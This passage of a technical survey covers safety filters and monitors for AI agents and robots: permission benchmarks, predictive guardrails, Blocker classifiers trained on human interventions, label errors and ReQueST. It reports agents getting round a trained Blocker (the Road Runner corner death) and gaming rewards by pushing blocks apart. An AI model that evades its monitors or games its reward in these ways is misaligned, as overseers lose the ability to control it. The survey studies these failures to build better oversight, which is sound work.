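A miss is an action that the model would execute when it should ask or block. The figures for permitted actions are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the three answers (execute, ask and block). WebSynthesis, a web world model, records no misses, but it never answers "ask". It blocks every unclear case, including those a user would have approved.

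The combined model in the last row learned from the benchmark's training cases, and its good score is partly misleading. Hu and colleagues wrote 30 sets of three matched cases, one for each possible answer. The combined model got all three right in only 9% of the sets, compared with 73% for an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The combined model may have learned which kinds of scenario usually call for a question without learning to check the permission.

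### Does the prediction improve the decision?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether agents benefit from predictions. They gave four agents office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without predictions, with predictions it could consult, or with a filter that checked its actions and sent blocked ones back for revision.

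With the filter, all four agents scored 3 to 10 points higher out of 100 on following the rules in the digital tasks, but three completed less of their work. In the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent, from 20% to 33%, and fell for the other three. The filter used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household ones. Predictions helped less when agents could choose whether to consult them. In the household tasks, no agent did so in more than 16% of the cases counted, and *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight (2026)* found similarly low use in other tasks.

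The models missed many risky actions, which are the ones a filter most needs to catch. Their overall accuracy often stayed high anyway because most actions were harmless. Several models detected far fewer risks when they had to predict more than one action ahead.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the filter's predictions for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. Reversing them raised the safety score to 90 and lowered completion to 14. Part of the apparent safety benefit therefore came from interrupting the agent, whatever the predictions said, because an agent that does less has fewer chances to break rules.

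Another experiment replaced the prediction with a real trial of each action in a separate copy of the software. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the tasks. The trial shows what one action does, but not whether the agent can still finish safely afterwards.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability (2026)* addresses this longer horizon with a filter built from logs of past runs. It calculates an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm during a task of limited length. The bound holds at a chosen confidence level for any agent that respects the filter, so replacing the language model doesn't require a new certificate. ReGuard, by contrast, learns from a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action, and few real software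 environments have such a simulator.

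## Classifiers trained on human interventions

A person watching an agent can recognise many dangers that nobody could write as a formula, and can stop the agent before it does harm. Each time the person blocks or allows an action, the program can store the state, the action and the decision as an intervention label. A classifier trained on these labels can later take over from the person. Unlike most safety critics, it needs no actual failures in its training data, because each blocked action is already an example of a hazard.

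### From a list of blocked actions to a classifier

The simplest version uses a table of blocked moves instead of a classifier. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) place a program that works with any learning algorithm between the agent and its environment. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. If the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the move, and the program leaves the agent where it was and gives it a reward of −200 or less. The program also adds the move to the table and blocks it automatically from then on. Once the agent has tried every catastrophic move, the human can stop watching.

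Abel and colleagues call this action pruning. They also analyse an overseer whose estimates of each action's long-run value are off by at most β. The overseer blocks every action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action always passes, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. An action that passes is at most 4β worse than the best one, because the rule allows a gap of 2β and each of the two estimates can be off by β. The agent could lose that much again at later steps, so the total loss can be larger.

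One test of pruning used Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. Over 400,000 actions, an agent free to break the speed limit had a total return about five times worse than one blocked from doing so. A short program did the blocking, so the test involved no human labels.

A table works only if states recur, and camera images almost never repeat exactly. Abel and colleagues therefore suggested replacing the table with a classifier. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with human overseers in *Trial without Error*.

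### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even at the start of training. For example, a learner may drive slowly but must not hit a pedestrian.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. A new agent played a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours while an overseer watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then paused the game and trained a small neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the overseer would have blocked it. The Blocker replaced the overseer permanently, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

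The researchers cared far more about misses than about false refusals. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Same move without firing | No catastrophes |
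| Road Runner | Agent dies on Level 1 | Agent chooses again | Deaths per frame fall from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to hurt learning, since the blocked agents improved faster and scored higher than agents that only received penalties. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but the aim was to have no deaths.

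An earlier Road Runner Blocker failed much more badly. Agents in this game can learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment lets them replay part of Level 1, where they score more than on Level 2. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to die another way, by running along the top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the Coyote, which chases it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looks unlike the others. Deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight.

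The agent found this gap by trial and error, under the reward pressure described earlier. The Blocker had learned from 20,000 frames labelled by a person, and the failure appeared only after the agent had played for 800 times that many frames. Retraining on corrected labels produced the better Blocker in the table.

The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe when tested on other agents, including agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It did this without preventing the agents from mastering the game. The agent previously rewarded for entering the zone is a hard test because it starts out seeking the catastrophe. But the forbidden zone in Pong is always in the same place, whereas Road Runner can die in many places, so the result is little evidence of how well a Blocker would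 handle more varied dangers.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were no longer blocked once the human stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents still kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

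To find out why, the researchers took a Pong agent trained behind the Blocker and counted its attempted catastrophes per episode:

| How the agent chooses | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent seems to have kept attempting catastrophic actions mainly because it forgot to avoid them. Switching off learning helped, whereas removing randomness while the agent was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its policy assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Lipton and colleagues had described the same cycle of forgetting and relearning. With a Blocker that no longer changes, each lapse leads only to a blocked attempt.

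### How long a person must watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these. The total human time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

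There were few observations per attempted catastrophe at first because an untrained agent keeps trying catastrophic actions. Blocked actions are penalized, so the agent learns to avoid them. After 200,000 frames, it tried to move the paddle to the bottom of the screen, which counted as a catastrophe, about once in 100,000 observations. If it had done so this rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour shifts.

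A safer agent makes labels scarcer, but a Blocker may still be necessary because the agent could forget or meet a situation in which its caution fails. The penalty can also leave whole areas without labels. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that labelling would have taken 70 hours, which they avoided by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

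Dangers that appear late in a task require even more human time. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and agents in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would be about two and a half years.

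One proposed remedy is to collect labels from an agent that seeks out catastrophes, perhaps after practising in a simulator. A faster-learning agent could reach distant dangers sooner, but it might also learn to avoid them before the person had collected enough examples.

### Catastrophes avoidable at the last moment

The researchers chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course just before they happened. In Pong, the agent only has to move the paddle up before the paddle enters the forbidden zone. The mistake that loses a point, by contrast, may come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, an overseer would have to play well enough to spot that mistake, and the classifier would have to learn the same skill.

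Abel and colleagues make the same point about fast cars, which cannot brake just before an obstacle. If the overseer takes 0.8 seconds to react, a car that needs 25 m to brake from 20 m/s will need 41 m to stop, so the overseer must start to react while the car may still look safe. The Atari tests show that a classifier can learn to recognise an imminent catastrophe, but they don't test whether it can use human labels to learn the point at which a state stops being recoverable. Most physical machines need this harder prediction.

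Human reaction time also limits this method in practice. The researchers could slow down an Atari game for the overseer, but slowing down a real car in traffic would change the task.

### Collecting labels from a model-based agent

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to reduce human labelling by changing the agent that the human watches (*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, 2019). Their agent uses a learned model of its environment for model predictive control, and its successful runs then give a second, model-free agent a head start. A person blocks unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps before a trained blocker takes over.

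They compared blockers trained on data from the two kinds of agent in Island Navigation, a small grid game where the agent must stay out of the water:

| Steps labelled | Model-based: hazards caught | Model-based: blocks that were correct | Model-free: hazards caught | Model-free: blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 69% | 98% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
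| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Both blockers caught about 98% of hazards on average, so the model-based data helped by reducing false refusals. With blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the combined system had 22 catastrophes during training in Island Navigation and 7 in an even simpler grid, compared with 157 and 54 for a model-free agent with a blocker.

These counts are high for blockers that missed so little in the test. In Island Navigation, adding a blocker reduced the model-free agent's catastrophes only from 188 to 157. As in Road Runner, the blockers did well on stored examples but less well on the actions the agent later proposed.

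### Calling a person only when needed

Saunders and colleagues also proposed letting the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in places where the Blocker is known to work. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person could come back whenever the agent was about to enter a new room. The program that decides when to call the person back must never miss a dangerous situation, since a new kind of catastrophe could then happen with nobody watching. If the task allows delays, the program can block any suspicious action and let the person judge it later.

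Robotics researchers developed this idea, mostly for robots that learn by imitating people. ThriftyDAgger, a well-known early system, requests human help when a state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a budget of interventions. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, states that requests must come early enough to prevent failure but rarely enough to save human effort.

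*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) trains a failure classifier on human interventions. In the first round of work, a person watches the robot throughout and takes over when something looks wrong. The states just before each takeover become the examples of failure. In later rounds, a learned world model simulates 200 possible ten-step futures, and the classifier scores them. The system calls the person if it repeatedly predicts failure or if the situation is unfamiliar.

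By the third round, the robot and human together completed 83% to 100% of attempts in four assembly and packing tasks, compared with 58% to 88% for ThriftyDAgger with a similar number of interventions. The classifier often disagreed with the person about when help was needed. The time both marked as dangerous was only 21% to 32% of the time that at least one of them did, though the other methods scored lower. Only one person supervised each task, and the tasks were slow enough for that person to correct most mistakes.

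A later version handles many tasks with one world model. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) retrain the failure classifier after each round on the latest interventions, so that it reflects the robot's current weaknesses. Robot and human together succeeded in over 95% of attempts, in simulation and on real robots. This figure includes the human's corrections, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier missed a failure.

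### Failure predictors in 2025 and 2026

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, reduce the fully supervised period to two practice runs. They train a function to give −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to the agent's actions when these differ too much from the expert's. A recursion like that of a safety critic spreads the scores to earlier states, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. After 2,000 steps of expert help in a driving simulator, the agent reached its destination in 82% of tests, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the recursion, it reached it in 57%. The expert was a neural network, so its interventions were more consistent than a person's would be.

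A sandwich-making robot provides a test with human operators. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, used 333 takeovers from 134 runs to train a mistake detector. Because operators react late, the researchers mark the mistake as starting 1.5 seconds before each takeover and leave out the ambiguous seconds before that. They compared this detector with one trained only on mistakes that people had marked by hand, with both set to raise false alarms on 5% of frames:

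| Measure | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeovers added |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

The improvement is large, and the extra labels took no additional work because the station already recorded when an operator was in control. However, the test also used takeovers to identify mistakes, so the alarm would not be penalized for missing one that the operators also overlooked. The alarm also comes several seconds after the mistake, so it can call an operator sooner but cannot block the action that caused the problem. All the results come from one task at one station.

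Interventions can also teach a robot how to recover. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) stores the state at each past intervention together with a better state that the robot reached later in the same run. When the robot stops making progress, the system finds a similar case and steers the robot towards the better state stored with it. In reinforcement learning on five real tasks, the share of steps controlled by a human fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, while average success rose from 81% to 88%. A system that tried to predict failures needed human control for 24.6% of steps and succeeded 77% of the time. Deng and colleagues say that people are still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, which are the cases that matter most for a safety filter.

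A robot can also decide when to call for help without intervention labels. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) compares each run with successful human demonstrations and calls an operator when the run strays too far from all of them. It adjusts the threshold after misses and false alarms. On four real tasks, the detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy, with failed and successful runs weighted equally. A run counted as a failure if the robot did not finish in time, so this figure includes detection of slow runs as well as dangerous ones. The system also cut the human intervention rate by more than half compared with earlier methods, and one operator could help several robots.

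*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that when interventions fall, a robot may need less help or may be failing more often without it. A fall in interventions is therefore not in itself evidence of safety. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot to ask for help when past experience suggests that it will be useful. In their tests, this reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novice operators without slowing experts. But a robot trained this way may not alert anyone to a danger if people have rarely managed to help with it.

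What these classifiers learn also depends on why people intervene. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to intervene when progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's action only 52% to 70% of the time. A classifier trained on such records may learn to predict when supervisors become impatient as well as when there is danger.

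## Errors in human intervention labels

An intervention label records that a person acted at a certain moment, but not whether the agent's proposed action was a hazard, which is the information a filter needs. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 cases in which drivers took over from a driver-assistance system, but analysed only 6,206. In the others, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, or the situation was unclear. The log records both planned turns and stops at red lights as takeovers. A planned turn is no evidence of danger, but a system that cannot recognise a red light might have driven through one.

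Even in steady traffic, a takeover may only mean that the driver would have braked sooner. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the moments before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a human would. That could be a sign of danger or just of an unfamiliar driving style.

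### Reaction delay

Suppose a camera records 20 frames a second and the overseer takes 0.6 seconds to react. When the agent starts doing something dangerous, 12 frames pass before the overseer blocks it. The program labels those 12 frames as safe and only the 13th as hazardous. If all 13 frames look alike to the classifier, the score that best fits these labels is 1/13, or about 0.08, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would block none of them. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same overseer would only make the estimate of 0.08 more precise.

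A filter trained on delayed interventions can also learn to act too late. If the braking car's overseer starts to react 25 m from the wall, the last point from which the car can stop, the car travels another 12 m during the 0.6-second delay. With a filter that copied this timing perfectly, the car would brake 13 m from the wall and hit it at nearly 14 m/s.

Many people take longer than 0.6 seconds to intervene. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed how long drivers need to resume control of an automated car. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. In 520 cases from the research literature, it was 2.72 seconds, or about 54 frames at 20 frames a second. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than average, so a correction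 based on the mean is too short for them. Takeover time is also measured from when the car asks for help, whereas an overseer without an alarm must first notice the problem.

Danger often continues after the person takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the time left before a collision, at current speeds, fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. It is reasonable to label the driver's braking as a safe action, but a classifier that sees only the state would learn from that label that some of the most dangerous moments are safe.

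### Correcting for delay

The simplest fix is to change the labels or weights in a fixed window before each intervention. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues do this in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) with Sirius, a system in which a robot learns by imitation while a person supervises it. They measured an average reaction time of 2 seconds, or about 15 robot actions, and gave the 15 actions before each intervention a weight of zero. They also weighted the person's corrections to make up half of the training data. For example, if corrections are 10% of the data, each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

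Sirius improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. Treating the actions before an intervention as ordinary robot data made the results worse. However, only one person supervised each task, so the 2-second window may not suit other people. Sirius also trains a task policy rather than a filter. Training a filter without the 15 actions before each intervention would remove many false "safe" labels. Labeling those actions as hazards instead would provide more examples of danger, but it would mislabel safe actions whenever the person reacted faster than usual.

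Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, show how badly a fixed window can work. People supervised a simulated car and graded each intervention from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash or a takeover too late to prevent one. The training program then compared pairs of short driving segments. If one segment led to an intervention and another did not, the first should have the higher total cost, provided that the overseer was at least as tolerant during the first. The program learned a cost for each action from these comparisons, using

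P(segment i is worse than segment j) = e^(Cᵢ) / (e^(Cᵢ) + e^(Cⱼ))

where Cᵢ is the summed cost of the actions in segment i. If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is about 0.88. No single action in the window has to take all the blame.

On a simulated highway, a policy trained with these costs crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a policy that only imitated the person's corrections. An earlier method with fixed windows failed in every run. When the researchers replaced the person's grades with rough guesses, the failure rate rose to 58%. At a simulated intersection, the failure rate fell only from 45% to 40%, partly because other cars often blocked the road.

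Another approach spreads the label over several past actions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER calculates the probability that the person was responding to each past action. In one game, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a key press comes at the end of an action, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to neural networks and allowed for delays of up to 4 seconds.

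Spreading credit avoids a sharp cut-off, but it still relies on an assumed range of delays. Dividing a label among many actions also makes it less informative, so the classifier needs more interventions to learn which actions prompted them.

Slowing the environment, as Saunders and colleagues did with Atari games, reduces the delay itself. At their labelling speed of 0.8 seconds per observation, one minute of play at 20 frames a second would take 16 minutes to label. Knox and Stone warn that slowing the environment can change the task, even in a simulation.

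### Mistakes and disagreement

When their first Road Runner classifier failed, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. Deaths fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000. By comparison, labelling all 20,000 frames at 0.8 seconds each would take about 4.4 hours. The experiment did not separate the effect of correcting the labels from the effect of retraining, but the twentyfold reduction suggests that the mistakes mattered a great deal.

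Errors in intervention labels can be corrected only if people agree on the right label. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same written rules to decide which of 56 actions by an autonomous agent called for intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three.

Plain percentages hide this disagreement because most actions get no flag. The first two annotators gave the same answer on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%. Given how rarely each flagged anything, chance alone would produce 78% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

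κ = (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The other two pairs of annotators scored 0.09 and −0.18. These figures are imprecise because there were only 56 actions, but they show how much the rule for combining labels matters. A filter trained to block anything that at least one annotator flagged would have 23 examples of hazards. Requiring two annotators to agree would leave six, and requiring all three would leave none.

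Experience also affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave the robot more time and intervened when they saw it failing or working inefficiently. A classifier trained on both groups' interventions gets conflicting labels for the same behaviour unless its input also identifies the operator.

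### Caution, trust and attention

People decide whether to intervene based on what they expect the robot to do next. *MILE* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. A person watching will grab the controls unless they expect the arm to stop. *MILE* models this decision by comparing the action the person would take with the action they expect from the robot. The larger the expected advantage of their own action, the more likely they are to intervene.

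Overseers who underestimate the robot label safe actions as hazards, while those who trust it too much label hazards as safe. Trust can also change during training. Zhu and colleagues expected overseers to become more tolerant as the policy improved, so they asked for later interventions as training went on. Overseers also intervened late without being asked to, either because they failed to react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. The same action can therefore be labeled a hazard early in training and safe later.

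Policies also learn less from late interventions. In a test with a simulated humanoid robot and a computer program as the overseer, Zhu and colleagues compared equally large sets of interventions with different delays. Policies trained on the most delayed set failed about three times as often as those trained on the least delayed.

An overseer's attention is likely to fade when there is little to do. In the Pong experiment, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about every two minutes at the overseer's labelling speed. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the interval grew to about 22 hours. An overseer who looks away for a minute will probably miss nothing, but any hazard in that minute gets a safe label. Recognising these late hazards is especially important for a filter because they are the ones a trained agent still attempts.

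TAMER avoids this problem by learning only when the person gives feedback, since a silent person may have stopped paying attention. A filter cannot simply copy that rule, because it needs examples of safe actions and an overseer who only blocks hazards never explicitly labels an action as safe.

### The missing counterfactual

When a person stops a car 15 m from a wall, nobody finds out whether the task policy would have braked at the next step, and the log contains a hazard label either way. If a trusting overseer misses a hazard, a crash may expose the error and allow the label to be corrected. An unnecessary intervention leaves no such evidence, so a cautious overseer's false alarms stay in the data.

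Zhu and colleagues used this asymmetry by also letting the simulated car drive without supervision and labelling its crashes automatically. Leaving out these runs raised the failure rate on the highway from 34% to 50%. Collecting such data on a real road would mean allowing the crashes that the overseer is there to prevent.

A simulator can also show what would have happened without an intervention, by restoring the state and letting the task policy continue. On a real machine, the motion after a takeover gives partial evidence. For example, if a car's gap to the car ahead keeps shrinking even under hard braking, the driver probably had good reason to act. If the gap quickly recovers, the driver may have acted unnecessarily or just in time.

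### Learning from the decision to intervene

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions as a reward signal. The step before each intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which people intervene. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions without a fixed window, as in a safety critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that always leads to an intervention 12 steps later has a value of about −0.89. An action that rarely leads to one has a value close to zero, even if it once preceded an intervention.

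The method doesn't require the person to be good at the task, only to recognise when the agent is doing badly. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated overseers of varying skill. One kind usually intervened when a separate value function rated the overseer's action as clearly better than the agent's, and another intervened at random. The table compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which imitates the overseer's corrections. A score of 100 matches a reference expert:

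| Task | RLIF, informed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

RLIF with informed interventions scored 108 at hopping, even when the overseer could score only about 15. Its performance fell when the value function that timed the interventions became less accurate. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes.

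Later evidence casts doubt on the simulated overseers. In *Q-OIL*, people tended to intervene when progress stalled, and the robot's actions just before an intervention were about as good, relative to the best available action, as its actions at other times. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the decision to intervene depends on the robot's path up to that point, and that many corrections come very late. A classifier given only the current state and action has no information about that path. Adding the recent history should help it predict interventions, though not necessarily danger.

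*Q-OIL* introduces a simulated overseer that usually intervenes when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with this overseer as with real people, but in a different order with simulated overseers that reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random. When four people supervised simulated robots, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted training time.

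*Q-OIL* gives the agent a bonus for actions taken by the person who intervenes. It estimates later rewards with a separate critic trained without the bonus, because otherwise the agent could learn to cause interventions to collect bonuses. On three real-robot tasks, success rates were 10–50% higher than with other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The bonuses help a task policy explore, but a filter can't use them to identify which earlier actions were hazardous.

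### Which errors more data removes

More data helps most with random labelling errors. If an overseer mislabels 10% of actions independently, a classifier with enough similar examples will learn a score of about 0.9 for hazards and 0.1 for safe actions, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If three overseers make independent mistakes at this rate, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. But the extra examples must come from situations similar to the mislabelled ones. A million more frames from the middle of the Road Runner screen would not correct a mislabelled death in the top right corner.

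Adding overseers can average out differences in experience and caution, but the labels will still reflect the group's usual standard, which may be wrong. Reaction delay affects every overseer, so collecting more labels reinforces the resulting error unless the program corrects for it. The same is true of misplaced trust if overseers share it. Longer sessions can make inattention worse because hazards become rarer as the agent improves.

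False hazard labels are especially persistent once a filter starts using them, because the filter blocks the actions that would give the agent the data to correct them. If the program also adds these blocked actions to the training data as hazards, each retraining will strengthen the original mistake. Correcting it requires someone to review the blocked actions or test them where a failure would do no harm.

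## Predicting catastrophes that are absent from the training data

A classifier trained on interventions needs examples of people blocking hazardous actions, and a safety critic usually needs records of failures, but sometimes a designer has neither. For example, a robot that works beside people must never strike anyone, so its owner cannot let it injure people to get training data for a predictor. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered an agent into obstacles to collect examples of failure, but this method is unsuitable when even one failure is unacceptable.

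If every example in the log is safe, a classifier can fit the data perfectly by calling everything safe, and more safe examples won't change that. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a related result: in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper defines the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of its chances at each step, so a 99.9% chance per step leaves only 37% after 1,000 steps.

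The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule: act if the current state is close to one where the mentor has already given relevant help, and otherwise ask. Other methods replace the mentor with a different source of knowledge, and each relies on its own assumption:

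| Source of knowledge | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| People judging imagined behaviour | The world model can show situations close to the catastrophe, and people recognise them |
| Simulators and other training environments | Dangers in use look and behave like those in training |
| Safe demonstrations | The agent can do its task while staying close to the demonstrations |
| Synthetic failures | The invented failures resemble real ones |
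| Vision-language models | General training is enough to recognise this danger in this machine's images |

The clearest report of zero failures comes from imagined behaviour in a toy navigation task. No test in a more realistic setting has clearly matched that result.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that learns from people's judgements of imagined behaviour. ReQueST trains a world model on recorded movements and uses it to generate sequences of states. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and ReQueST converts their predictions into a reward using a fixed value for each label. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent uses them to plan its actions. ReQueST changes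 the agent's plans rather than filtering its actions, but a filter could use the same predictions of the "unsafe" label.

Randomly invented sequences may rarely come near a catastrophe, so the program searches for the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the world model, so a large λ keeps it realistic. J measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J, each of which favours a different kind of sequence:

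- sequences on which the networks disagree
- sequences with a high predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good
- sequences with a low predicted reward, which give the person more unsafe states to label
- sequences unlike any the person has already labelled

In the safety test, a simulated agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it started in the lower left, where it rarely came near the trap. It then had to reach the goal from the upper right. Two comparison methods used labels only on real movements. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

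The test strongly favoured the method. With λ set to zero, the method could place the agent anywhere in the square, including places the agent could not reach from the start. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a check where this setting should work and fully realistic sequences should fail. A program supplied the labels, so they contained no human mistakes. The world model learned from random movements, which on a real machine could cause the catastrophe that the method is meant to prevent. In a car-racing game with images, fully realistic sequences worked best, partly because people would find unrealistic ones hard to judge.

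### ReQueST with people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the random movements with careful human exploration. Their agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls and falling off the edge counted as a failure.

Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, which produced about 10 million frames for the world model. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching 700 clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. They were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, even if it had not fallen. The agent planned by simulating 128 random sequences of 100 steps, choosing the one with the highest predicted reward and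 carrying out its first 50 actions.

Even in the best case, a standard reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent made few safety errors in the final tests, but it ate only two apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half the episodes.

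The world model might have learned what falling looks like from the contractors' falls. To check this, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new curves. The agent was about as safe as before. People had marked the area near the edge as bad, so the agent could avoid falling without any example of a fall.

In another version, the danger was a pair of blocks, and the distance between them set the agent's reward. The standard agent learned to push them apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely did the task. Only ReQueST agents collected apples successfully, though they touched the blocks more often in the smaller arenas, where the blocks were harder to avoid.

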